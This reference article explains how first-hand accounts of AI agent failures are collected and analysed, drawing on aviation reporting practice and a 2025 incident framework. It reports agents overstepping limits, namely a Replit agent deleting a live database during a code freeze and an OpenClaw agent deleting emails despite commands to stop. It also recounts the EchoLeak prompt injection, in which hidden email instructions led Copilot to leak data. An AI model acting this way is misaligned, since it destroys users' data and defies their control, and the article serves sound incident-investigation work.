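# First-hand accounts of AI agent failures: how they are collected and what they can show

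## What a first-hand account of an agent failure contains

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools (files, accounts, code, web services) towards a goal that someone gave it. Companies sell agents that write and run software, answer customers, operate a web browser or make purchases. When an agent fails, it may delete a folder, send a message under someone's name or run up a bill. A first-hand account is a description of such a failure by someone who was present, ran the agent or was harmed. Press summaries draw on these accounts but leave out much of what they contain.

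*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts a small case from 2024. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude that could run commands on his machine. He didn't know the address of another computer on his network, so he asked the agent to connect to it, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent made system changes that nobody had intended and left the computer unusable. Shlegeris could say what he had asked for and what he found when he came back, but he needed a record to know what the agent had done in between.

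### Agents, incidents and near misses

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adopts the European Union's description of agentic AI for its work on security incidents. In that description, an agent pursues a goal with little human involvement and without step-by-step instructions, while other AI systems perform isolated tasks. When a translation program garbles a sentence, the input and output describe nearly the whole event. An account of an agent's failure also has to include the sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, reads from memory and responses from other systems, because the step that did the damage may come long after the step that made it likely. The agent also combines tools and data as it works, so the conditions behind a failure may never have existed during testing.

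Here, an incident is an event in which an agent's action or failure to act harmed someone. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone caught it or by chance. The OECD, which runs a monitor of AI incidents, uses "incident" in *Name it to tame it* only for events that cause actual harm (to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment) and calls an event with only potential harm a "hazard". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, as safety science generally does. If an agent tries to delete a folder but fails because it lacks permission, the event is an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's. Two collections of "incidents" may therefore contain different kinds of events.

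Readers can also mistake a failure that researchers staged for one that harmed someone. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes, after repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out a user's data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes the Replit deletion as realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. It classes the Copilot attack as demonstrated only, because nobody had documented harm to a customer, although a paper about the attack used the phrase "real-world exploit" in its title.

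### Three questions to put to every account

News stories about agent failures mostly don't explain what the agent was doing, what context it lacked or what losses the incident caused. A reporter who writes that an agent wiped a database will rarely have the wording of the instruction, the list of permissions or the number of hours people spent on recovery. Incident databases that draw on news articles have the same gaps. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases lack activity logs (the stored record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and, where kept, its written reasoning), system details and information about tools. A later section measures these gaps.

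An account first needs to describe the agent's activity in more detail than "it was fixing a bug". Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy the agent exercised, and the tools it could use from the tools it called. In one of their examples, an agent's code makes private data public. A human may have pressed "approve" before the code went live, or the user may have authorised the agent to act continuously with nobody checking. These two failures would call for different remedies even if the faulty code were identical. It also matters whether the agent was acting under a user's own identity, with all of that user's access, or under a separate one with its own limits. A log can show which commands ran and under which account, but not what the user meant by the instruction or whether the person who pressed "approve" had read the code.

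Context is all the text and other data available to the model when it acts. Missing context is information the agent needed and did not have. (Unused context, which the agent had been given but did not act on, is a separate fault, covered in the section on the 2025 framework.) Even a log that shows everything the agent had in front of it cannot show the missing fact. Suppose that a folder named "old" holds the only copy of someone's research data. If this is not written down in any file, it will not be in the log either, and only a person who knows the folder can supply it. That person cannot reconstruct from memory what was in the model's context when it acted, and neither can anyone else if the record is gone. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the relevant context may exist only briefly and may not outlast the incident, so they want systems to store it in full and in a form that resists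 tampering.

If the log includes the agent's written reasoning, the false assumption may appear there in plain words. This is very useful evidence but not proof, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues give this caveat about their own method.

The log records almost none of the harm a failure causes. It shows a deletion, for example, but not the weekend that three people spent rebuilding the data. The OECD notes that money lost and people affected can be counted, while damage to a reputation is harder to quantify. Recovery time falls somewhere between, since salaried staff don't bill for it. For software incidents, the workbook version of Google's *Postmortem Culture* criticises a sample report whose only number is how long the problem lasted, and sensibly recommends a well-informed estimate of the impact even where no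 hard data exist.

Witnesses can misjudge measurements, though. Aviation provides a clear example because aircraft carry both a crew and a recorder. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the distance on the flight data recorder. A National Academies committee that reviewed a NASA survey of pilots found a related problem in the questionnaire, where some questions asked for information that a pilot would probably not have known without an analysis after the flight. Asking an agent's user "which tool call caused the deletion?" risks the same mistake. But witnesses, unlike logs, can answer follow-up questions. The *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA paper, argues that people running a well-built reporting system can ask why something failed and will frequently get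 an answer.

### Who holds the evidence

The operator, the outside victim, the product's deployer and the model's developer may each hold part of the evidence about an incident.

The operator is the person or organisation that started the agent and gave it its access. In the simplest case, this is the user. Operators know the task, the wording of the request, the accounts and permissions they gave the agent, their browser settings and the software on their machine. If they are watching, they usually see the agent's messages and, with many coding tools, its commands. They normally do not see the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the company behind the product places before the user's own, or the filters that the agent's inputs and outputs pass through.

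An outside victim, someone harmed by an agent they did not run, can describe only what reached them, such as a post about them, an email, a card charge or a service that stopped working. Their account can be excellent evidence of harm, with dates and screenshots. But they cannot normally see what the operator asked for or what access the agent had, and they may not know who the operator is or whether an agent was involved.

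The deployer turns a model into a product. It writes the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's inputs and passes its requests to tools, and it is best placed to keep the activity log. The developer trained the model and knows how it was trained, what data was used, and what changed between versions. One company is often both deployer and developer. Ezell and colleagues observe that such companies can analyse incidents thoroughly in private but have little incentive to share some of what they find.

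Even a complete log may leave out relevant events. If an agent works in a browser and the log consists of snapshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Companies also delete logs after a time. Ezell and colleagues found in May 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, while both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers contracts under which they stored nothing. A victim who takes two months to work out what happened may therefore find that nobody can check the account any more. A user who sends OpenAI a complaint can attach the conversation's identifier, which the company can then use to look up the matching record.

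Asking more than one party about incidents seems to have helped modestly in two settings outside AI. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, mostly through one central channel. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added detail to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. In an emergency department, clinical staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also identified some. The gain may well be larger for agents, since the person harmed and the person with the permissions list can be strangers. More witnesses can also mean more disagreement, and Pustozerova and colleagues allow that there may be different "realities" of what happened between a person and an agent rather than a single truth.

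### Selection and the missing denominator

Every collection of accounts meets two limits, and both of them are older than AI.

People choose whether to report a failure, so the available reports are not a representative sample. The FAA lists reasons why people don't report: they have never heard of the reporting system, they have little motive to use it (and motives differ a lot between parts of the aviation community), or the event did not seem serious enough. Some who do report want to play down their own fault. Accounts of agent failures are likely to be distorted in further ways. A software developer with a large online following has a reason to write up a spectacular deletion, and a company in the middle of a contract dispute has a reason to keep quiet. Kumar and colleagues note that controls that work are seldom reported, and that the number of entries in their registry depends on who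 publishes. Reports may also go unchecked. NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the public archive of reports from pilots and other aviation staff, calls the reporters' narratives an exceptionally rich source but states that NASA does not verify them.

The second limit is that a catalogue of incidents lacks a denominator, the total amount of agent use in which they occurred. For example, a catalogue might hold 50 reports about agent A, which its customers ran 1,000 times, and 50 about agent B, which its customers ran 1,000,000 times. If every failure led to exactly one report, A failed in 5% of its runs and B in 0.005%, but the catalogue would list the same number of reports for each.

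The two limits also multiply. What a catalogue shows is

reports = runs × share of runs that fail × share of failures that someone reports

and it shows only the left-hand side. If B's customers report just one failure in a thousand, B failed 50,000 times, or in 5% of its runs, and is no safer than A. Knowing the number of runs would therefore not be enough. (Counting runs is awkward anyway, when one run lasts two minutes and another two days.) A rising count over time has the same ambiguity, since it could come from worse agents, from more use or from people growing keener to report.

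Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* describes the US regulator's archive of reports about faulty medical devices. It warns readers not to use the archive to calculate rates, track changes in rates or compare devices, partly because problems are under-reported and the archive doesn't show how often people use the devices. It also cautions that a report does not by itself establish that the device caused the harm, and this applies equally to reports about agents.

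The FAA advises against using pilot reports to infer distributions or trends but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards. Similarly, one well-documented account of an agent deleting a database can show that an agent with certain permissions is able to do this, and may show how it happened, but even fifty such accounts would not show that it happens often.

### Postmortems and benchmarks

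The most structured kind of account is the postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's book on keeping large computer systems running, defines it as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to limit or resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up actions meant to stop a recurrence. The writer works back from the harm to its causes. This risks hindsight bias, since someone who already knows the outcome can easily stop at the first plausible cause, and that is a good reason to check the log as well as ask the witness.

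A benchmark's designer fixes a task, a set of tools and a test for success, then runs the agent a known number of times. This gives a failure rate, which postmortems can't provide, but only for situations the designer thought to build. InjecAgent, a benchmark from 2024, combines 17 tools that a user might give an agent with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. Each case hides an attacker's instruction in the data that a tool returns. Kumar and colleagues compare it with their registry, where 92 of the 487 records are no-adversary failures, meaning that no attacker provoked them. Of those 92, 87 did real harm. They include destructive commands and publications that nobody had ordered. An agent could resist every attack in InjecAgent and still do any of these things. Testing for them would require varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery, with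 no attacker present.

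## Pilot reports and what made pilots send them

Aviation researchers have collected first-hand accounts of error for about eighty years. In July 1945 the psychologist Paul Fitts came to Wright Field in Ohio to help found a psychology branch at the US Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory. Late that year he and Captain Richard Jones began asking pilots about their mistakes. In 1947 they published two reports, one on 460 errors in operating cockpit controls and the other on 270 errors in reading instruments. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (The Mobility Forum, 2022) confirms the figure of 460.

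### How Fitts and Jones questioned pilots

The instrument report, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), gives a detailed account of the method. Fitts and Jones tried out different questions and kept seven. In the one on instruments, they asked a pilot to "describe in detail some error which you have made" in reading an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions, or such an error by someone "whom you were watching at the time". They asked for one event in this question, and did not ask what caused it or how often such errors happened. A separate question covered errors in using controls.

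Fifty pilots gave individual interviews after receiving the questions about a day earlier. The interviewers recorded everything on magnetic wire and spoke only when an account needed more detail. Another fifty pilots answered in groups of five to ten. Fitts and Jones also sent a printed form to serving pilots and to former military pilots at universities. Everyone answered anonymously. Fitts and Jones accepted only detailed factual accounts from the pilot who had made the error or from an eyewitness.

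Only 187 of the 524 returned forms described an instrument error, a much lower yield than the question about controls produced. Fitts and Jones suggested that pilots may make fewer errors with instruments, or that they may fail to notice these errors or find them harder to remember and describe. The forms could not show which explanation was right. Reports of agent failures raise the same doubt, because users can't report a wrongly edited file that they never opened.

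A newspaper of the time printed a breakdown of control errors from "an air force study" under the headline *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*. The study was very probably Fitts and Jones's, since the article quotes Robert Garrett, an accident investigator who is on the distribution list of their instrument report. Half of the errors were substitutions, in which the pilot operated the wrong control. Confusion between the wing flaps and the landing gear alone made up one in eight of all errors. In most aircraft those two controls were in the same area, and sometimes they had the same shape. In nearly a fifth of the errors, the pilot moved a control too far, too little or too slowly, and in nearly another fifth, the pilot forgot to do something. In the rest, the pilot moved a control the wrong way, moved it by accident or could not reach it.

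The instrument errors also clustered. In 36 accounts, 13% of the total, pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The altimeter covered some 40,000 feet on a dial less than three inches across, with three pointers, and a pilot had to tell apart about 2,000 intervals. Most of those who misread it thought they were higher than they were. In one account, a B-29 pilot practising night landings flew the whole approach 1,000 feet too low and hit the ground short of the runway. The aircraft bounced, kept flying and landed with a ruined nose wheel.

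Fitts and Jones concluded that instrument errors were not confined to any group of pilots or level of experience, and that proper design should eliminate most of them. But they had started by assuming that many "pilot errors" were really design faults. The pilots' accounts fit this assumption very well but did not prove it, since a pilot who describes his own mistake has some reason to blame the dial. Fitts and Jones treated their categories of error as a source of hypotheses. Their colleague Walter Grether was already running a separate study of how accurately people could read the altimeter and several alternative dials. Accounts of agent failures could lead to experiments in the same way. If forty users gave an agent the wrong permission on the same screen, someone could test another version of the screen before calling the mistakes user error.

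The two men even attempted some rates. Pilots reported 140 errors by day and 80 by night, and since most flying took place by day, Fitts and Jones judged errors somewhat likelier at night. For this they needed some idea of how much people flew at each time, which the accounts could not supply. (It is also possible that a scare in the dark is easier to remember.)

Later researchers asked drivers and computer users versions of the same questions. According to *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989), the categories for control errors carried over better than those for instrument errors. This is a good reason to borrow the questions for agents, but a weaker reason to borrow the categories. An agent that runs a deletion on the live database instead of the test copy has made something like a substitution error, but the cause may have nothing in common with that of a pilot grabbing the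 wrong lever.

### The critical incident technique

The psychologist John Flanagan developed this kind of questioning into a general method during the Second World War and published it in 1954. Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, reports that Flanagan asked combat veterans for incidents that had significantly helped or harmed their mission. He also asked pilots to recall a time they had felt disoriented in combat and describe what they saw, heard or felt that brought it on. The University of Warwick reproduces his definition of the technique as a set of procedures for collecting direct observations of human behaviour. When an incident involves an AI agent, there is the agent's behaviour to observe as well as the person's.

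Woolsey, who used the technique to study close friendships, sets out five steps. The examples about agents here are additions to her account.

1. State the aim of the activity in everyday words. Respondents use this statement to choose which incidents to tell, so a vague aim brings in vague stories. "Safe use of agents" would be too loose. "The agent finishes the task without damaging anything else" gives people something to compare an event with.
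2. Specify who will observe, what they will observe and which events count. An observer can be anyone who knows the activity and saw it first hand. A study of coding agents might take any event in which an agent changed or deleted something its user wanted to keep.
3. Collect the accounts, usually by interview, with questions tested in advance. Woolsey had to widen the phrase "your best friend" to take in a close friend, because the original wording irritated some men who had no single best friend. The collector goes on until a hundred further incidents add only two or three new kinds of behaviour. Flanagan thought that this could take as few as 100 incidents or as many as 4,000.
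4. Analyse the accounts by sorting them into groups that seem to belong together. Woolsey found this the hardest part, and it is unavoidably subjective. She threw out her own first grouping and started again, after noting for each incident its background, what led up to it, who made the difference and what came of it.
5. Interpret and report the findings. The researcher decides how general the headings should be and describes the people who answered, because they determine to whom the results apply.

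A usable account gives facts about a particular event in which behaviour significantly affected the outcome. "I asked it to tidy my downloads and it deleted the folder with my tax records" describes an incident, while "The agent is careless with files" is a general impression. The technique aims to cover the range of things that happen, so it doesn't require a representative sample. Woolsey considers it more important to include some people of every relevant kind, which for agents would mean outside victims as well as operators.

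Two of Flanagan's rules need care when applied to agents. He took full, precise detail as the sign of an accurate account and vagueness as a warning. But an operator may ask the agent why it deleted a folder and paste its answer into the account, and a language model can produce precise detail whether or not it is true. Flanagan also required direct observation, but an operator may not see what the agent does. Buck Shlegeris, for example, did not see his agent run the commands that broke his computer. An interviewer should therefore ask separately what the person saw, what the log recorded, what explanation the agent later gave and what the person has worked out since.

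The stopping rule may also fail over time. New failures can stop appearing in a collection and then start again when a vendor releases a new model or connects the agent to a new tool, so collectors would need to reopen the collection from time to time.

### NASA's reporting system

Fitts and Jones went to the pilots, but a standing system has to wait for pilots to come forward, so it must give them a reason to. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 near Washington in 1974. Pilots at another airline had earlier run into the same danger and told their company, but according to NASA (2021), there was no way to share the information with other airlines. The FAA collected reports itself under its first reporting programme, and an early FAA form promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. NASA took over collection in April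 1976, though the FAA still pays for the system and grants the protection from penalties. AOPA, the association of aircraft owners and private pilots, describes NASA as a buffer between the people who report lapses and the people who police them, and notes that the idea initially met with scepticism.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers "or any other person" to tell NASA about actual or potential safety problems. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the analysts who read the reports have more than 175,000 hours of combined flying experience in over 90 kinds of aircraft, and the staff also includes people with research experience in psychology.

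The reporter's name and contact details go on a detachable strip of the form. While NASA has the strip, an analyst can phone the reporter about anything unclear and add the answers to the record. NASA then returns the strip, so the pilot has dated proof of filing and NASA no longer has the name. According to NASA (2021), the analysts also remove company names and anything else that could identify those involved. The rest of the report goes into a public database. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts someone who can correct it. NASA also shares lessons from the reports through research studies and a newsletter called *CALLBACK*, as its *Program Briefing* describes.

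The FAA waives only the penalty for a violation and may still find that the pilot committed one. To qualify for the waiver, according to NASA, the violation must have been inadvertent and must not point to a lack of competence or qualification. The pilot must also have had no finding of a violation in the previous five years and must file a report within ten days. According to NASA slides, the ten days can also run from when the pilot became aware of the violation, or should have, and the pilot has to prove the filing date. Neither the waiver nor the promise of confidentiality covers accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of either to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached.

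Because ASRS excludes accidents, it mainly collects reports of near misses. A reporting system for AI agents with the same exclusion would turn away reports of actual harm, such as an agent deleting a user's database.

By September 2017 the system had taken in over 1,485,000 reports in its 41 years and was receiving more than 7,900 a month. NASA had issued over 6,350 alerts, roughly one for every 230 reports. People commonly treat the archive as a statistically valid dataset, despite the FAA's advice against reading trends into pilot reports, according to an aviation reference page, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. The waiver probably affects which reports are filed, because it gives pilots who have strayed from their assigned altitude a strong reason to file, while those who have noticed a confusing chart have only their public spirit. The same page says that many airlines now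 monitor recorded flight data automatically and reward crews for explaining an alert to the company, and that this may change which reports go to NASA. The mix of reports could then shift even if pilots flew as before.

### What people harmed by agents stand to gain or lose

Most people who run agents have no licence that a regulator could suspend, so a waiver like the FAA's would not benefit them. They have other reasons to speak or keep quiet, and these affect both whether they write an account and what they include in it.

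People whose agent has just deleted their files write to the vendor's support desk in the first hours, or post on a forum where one of its engineers might see them, because they want the files back. These early accounts are probably exact about what disappeared, but the writers may not yet know the cause. Their attempts at recovery can also destroy evidence, for instance if they reinstall the software or restore the whole machine from a backup. Once they have the files back, they no longer have their main reason to write, which may help explain why people seldom report safeguards that worked.

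A customer who wants a refund or a repair may have the most leverage by complaining publicly. The customer is likely to dwell on the vendor's faults and mention only briefly the broad permissions they gave the agent. If the vendor settles, it may ask the customer to stop discussing the case, which leaves a public account of the loss but not of how it was resolved.

People with a legal claim have a strong reason to save logs, invoices and emails before they expire, and to put a figure on their loss. But their lawyers have a reason to keep them quiet, since the other side could use any difference between an early account and later testimony. A researcher may therefore get excellent records two years late, or none. Paying for accounts, which a later section discusses with a survey of users, can attract people who otherwise gain nothing from talking, but it can also attract people who have no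 failure to report.

Embarrassment discourages operators from reporting agent failures, much as fear of the FAA discourages pilots from reporting their own mistakes. An employee who gave an agent the password to a live database may fear losing their job, and a freelancer may fear losing clients. Unlike the FAA's penalties, these come from an employer or a client, and no public body can waive them. Outside victims have no such mistake to hide, but if an agent has published something damaging about them, complaining in public may draw more readers to it.

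A coding agent's activity log is the most useful evidence of a failure, but it is risky to share because it can contain passwords, unreleased source code and customers' personal data from files the agent read. A pilot can give a full account of misreading an altimeter without revealing anything of the kind. Removing secrets from a log takes time and skill, and a nervous owner may cut the lines needed to explain the failure. Hiding the reporter's identity is also harder than for a pilot, since user names, file paths and project names may appear throughout thousands of lines. A collector could reduce the risk by asking only for the instruction, the harmful action and the steps just before it, then questioning the operator about the rest, but this would sometimes miss an early step that led to the failure.

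### Who could protect the reporter

No single body has the power over agent users that the FAA has over pilots, so protection would have to come from whoever can harm the person reporting, which for many operators is the employer. Some airlines run their own programmes, in which pilots report mistakes to the company and the FAA grants them limited immunity, usually under an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. The *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* credits these programmes with gathering detail about one organisation that might not reach a national system in volume. A firm whose staff use agents could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an inadvertent failure within ten days. That promise would not bind the firm's customers, though, and victims outside the firm could not file reports, because such programmes are closed to outsiders.

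The vendor could promise not to close the account of a customer who reports in good faith, or enforce its terms of use against them. Many software companies already make a similar promise to people who find security flaws. But a vendor that collects reports has an interest in defending its product, and a customer planning a legal claim would be unwise to confide in it.

A university or charity has no penalty to waive. It can offer confidentiality, but a court may order it to produce whatever it holds. A collector can partly solve this without special powers by doing as NASA does and returning the strip that identifies the reporter, since nobody can force it to reveal a name it no longer has. But it then can't go back to the reporter if the vendor disputes the account or an outside victim of the same incident comes forward later.

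In January 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a proposed framework for reporting AI incidents. It would combine mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from people involved, and incidents found by journalists and watchdogs. According to a summary by Strad, a technology worker, the form for voluntary reporters would have some optional fields to make people less reluctant to fill it in. An independent agency would investigate root causes. The framework also raises the possibility of automatic recording, similar to aircraft flight recorders.

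A shorter form saves people time but does little to reassure an employee who is afraid of being found out. People may well skip the technical fields that investigators need most. When a report lacks detail, NASA can call the person who filed it, and a voluntary system for reporting agent failures would need staff who could do the same. Automatic recording would supply the missing detail, but the logs would also contain the secrets that make people reluctant to share them.

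Following NASA's model of confidentiality would make the reports less useful, because NASA removes the names of companies as well as people. Other customers can't learn which product to be wary of from a report that "a coding agent" deleted "a database", and the report also leaves out the model version and the tools, which may be part of the cause. But if the collector published the product's name along with the date and the details, the vendor could identify the customer from its logs. A collector could publish the product's name, make the other details less specific, and send the full account to the vendor only with the reporter's consent. People in a dispute with the vendor would probably refuse, and they may have suffered some of the worst losses.

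## What to ask: a 2025 framework for agent incidents

People who describe an agent's failure mostly answer the questions they are asked, so a researcher has to decide beforehand which facts matter. In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues listed the possible causes of an incident and worked out what evidence would reveal each one. They took this approach from the study of human error. Aviation investigators, for instance, use a scheme that traces an accident from the unsafe act back through the surrounding conditions and supervision to the organisation's practices. Ezell and colleagues trace an agent's failure through a similar chain.

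### Three kinds of cause

System factors are faults in the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial by itself. Since even the developer could only offer a hypothesis, users had little chance of identifying the cause. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

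Contextual factors concern the task, tools and information available in a particular use of the agent. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that looks up people's past orders to give them personal advice. When the agent reaches the order system's request limit, it can't see the history and gives generic advice. Other contextual factors include a vague instruction, a web page with false content, and access to more tools than the task needs.

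Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent does with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues sort them into errors of observing, understanding, deciding and acting, and illustrate each with a coding agent that has to add Stripe's payment service to a web application. When observing, the agent might overlook an existing route for handling requests and plan a duplicate. When understanding, it might misread what a subscription plan involves and so write no code to bill customers again when the next payment is due. When deciding, it might choose to build its own form for card details even though Stripe supplies safer ready-made ones. When acting, it might leave out the code that handles errors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe patterns in the agent's outputs and behaviour, and do not claim that an agent has a mind like a person's.

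Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors bring them about, so one incident will often have entries under all three headings. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an agent send a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter out the text is a system factor. The developer could improve the filter, or someone could block the agent from visiting such pages. Ezell and colleagues admit that the line between system and context can blur, and they advise analysts to put a factor under whichever heading best points to a remedy. That is sensible for a single investigation but less helpful for comparing two hundred accounts, because two analysts with different remedies in mind could sort the same incident differently.

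### The worked case: EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, the flaw behind the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The email contained hidden instructions, and the attack required no action from the user. Under system factors, they note that Copilot's scaffolding neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the confidential output from going to an outsider. The contextual factor was the email, which was in an inbox that Copilot could read. They offer two possible cognitive errors. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, an error of understanding, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway, an error of decision.

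Public information was not enough to determine which of these happened. To find out, an investigator would need the activity log with the email, intermediate prompts and outputs, as well as the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the documentation and change logs of Copilot's defences, to check whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

EchoLeak shows how much a public advisory leaves out. It is a poor test of what witnesses can add, because researchers discovered the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, so there is no harmed user to interview. Under the OECD definitions that Ezell and colleagues adopt, EchoLeak would be a hazard, and they don't work through a case in which somebody suffered a loss.

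Their framework also assumes that the agent did what the report describes. AI Investigations, a website for people who have to investigate such incidents, objects that the framework does not cover competing hypotheses or cases in which an agent pursues a goal of its own. The objection about goals is a little harsh, since Ezell and colleagues list unwanted goals among the things that training can reinforce. The lack of competing hypotheses matters a good deal for first-hand accounts, because an outside victim may blame an agent for something a person did, and a scheme for sorting an agent's errors has no category for that.

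### What to report, what to keep, and who has it

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information on tools. For each, they recommend some items for the incident report and a larger set that developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for them.

The report should contain an activity log with the sensitive parts removed. It should link to any published documentation of the model and give the exact versions of the model and the system, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For every tool, it should give the name and version, what the tool lets the agent do, which data or services it reaches, how to use it, what login it requires and what it collects about the user. If these details are on a public web page, the report can link to an archived copy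 from the time of the incident.

Developers and deployers should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers. They should also keep training and testing records and a log of what changed with each version. Ezell and colleagues want tool records to show what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after (the contents of a shopping cart, for example). If an incident is severe enough, they want developers to let investigators try to re-run what happened on the same version of the system, either on site or through a special connection.

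The kinds of cause in the table below follow Ezell and colleagues. The last two columns are this reference's own judgement. If neither the harmed user nor the outside victim can supply an item, only the developer or deployer can.

| Item | Cause it could reveal | Harmed user who ran the agent | Outside victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Only if they wrote it or host the agent | No |
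| User's instructions | Contextual | Yes | No |
| Pages, emails and files the agent read | Contextual | Partly | Only their own |
| Logs of filters and other scaffolding | System | Only if they host the agent | No |
| Written reasoning | All three | Often just a summary | No |
| Responses and actions | All three | Mostly | Only what reached them |
| Times and identifiers | All three | Yes | For what reached them |
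| Training records and change logs | System | No | No |
| Exact versions and settings | All three, mainly through a re-run | Partly | No |
| Access to the system for a re-run | All three | Current version only | No |
| Tool names, versions and functions | Contextual | Yes | Rarely |
| Permissions and logins | Contextual | Yes | No |
| State of the tool, and its errors | Contextual | Partly | If the agent used their service |

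Ezell and colleagues treat the user's instructions as evidence of contextual factors only, which looks too narrow. Nobody can tell that an agent misread an instruction without seeing the instruction, so a researcher should ask for the exact wording in every case.

How much a harmed user can supply depends heavily on where the agent runs. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users install on their own machines. They carried out one action at a time and compared the disk before and after. OpenClaw's files included the user's messages, the tool calls with their results, and older copies of the settings. A user of a hosted product would have to ask the company for much of this. With some models, the files also held reasoning and tool calls that OpenClaw never displayed, so a user may truthfully report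 that nothing looked wrong even though the machine holds a record of the mistake. The reasoning was often incomplete, however, because the companies behind the leading models passed on only summaries.

The table also shows that harmed users can supply much of the evidence of contextual factors but very little of the evidence of system factors. A researcher who interviews only users will therefore tend to find contextual causes, whether or not these are the most common. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) makes a similar point with an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that supplied the model can trace this to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm has the logs but not the model, so it can establish only part of what happened, with medium confidence.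 A regulator who sees only the outputs can demonstrate the harmful behaviour but can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs. The paper concludes that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest to reach for the party first affected.

### Preserving the evidence

Ending the program stops an agent that is deleting files, but it also destroys whatever the program held in memory, including the context the agent was working from. *First Hours*, a June 2026 guide from AI Investigations, recommends the mildest step that stops the harm. The first is to revoke the agent's passwords and access keys, so that it keeps running but can no longer use the services they gave it access to. If that isn't enough, the operator can disconnect the machine from the network, and then suspend the program, which freezes its memory so it can be copied. Ending the program is the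 last step, preferably after photographing the screen. Anyone's physical safety takes priority over all of this.

The guide describes itself as "not yet battle-tested", and its ladder of steps suits people who run an agent on their own machine. Customers of a hosted agent can't suspend a program on the company's servers, but they can withdraw the agent's access, save the conversation and ask the company to keep its records. Even an expert may have no time for the gentler steps. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent kept deleting a Meta director's emails despite repeated commands to stop, until the director ended the program at the machine.

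Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory go first, followed by the context assembled for the model and the traffic between agent and tools. Logs, if enabled, last longer. The trained model and its training data last longest, but they normally stay with the developer. An investigator should begin with the shortest-lived evidence available, though much of it will be gone unless the software was already recording it. Gruber and Hilgert found, for example, that OpenClaw does not store the full context the model received.

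Ordinary users may therefore lose more through what they do next. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs once they are more than 24 hours old, and it runs this clean-up when the program starts. Someone who restarts it two days later to find out what went wrong can wipe the logs of the failure by doing so. (The transcripts of sessions are safer, since OpenClaw only renames them when a user deletes a session.)

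Evidence outside the machine can change too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, raises the case of a web page that diverted an agent and has since changed or disappeared. An outside victim can often save a dated copy of a post or message before anyone takes it down. Other companies may also hold copies. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, note that data about users' behaviour may survive with third parties after one company has deleted it.

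The model can also change. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may update or retire it without notice, and they call for a verifiable record that links an observed behaviour to the exact version that produced it. Until such records exist, users should at least write down the product, the model's name and the date. Even with the right version, a failure that doesn't recur is weak evidence against the person who reported it, because an agent can handle the same request in different ways. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of standing notes.

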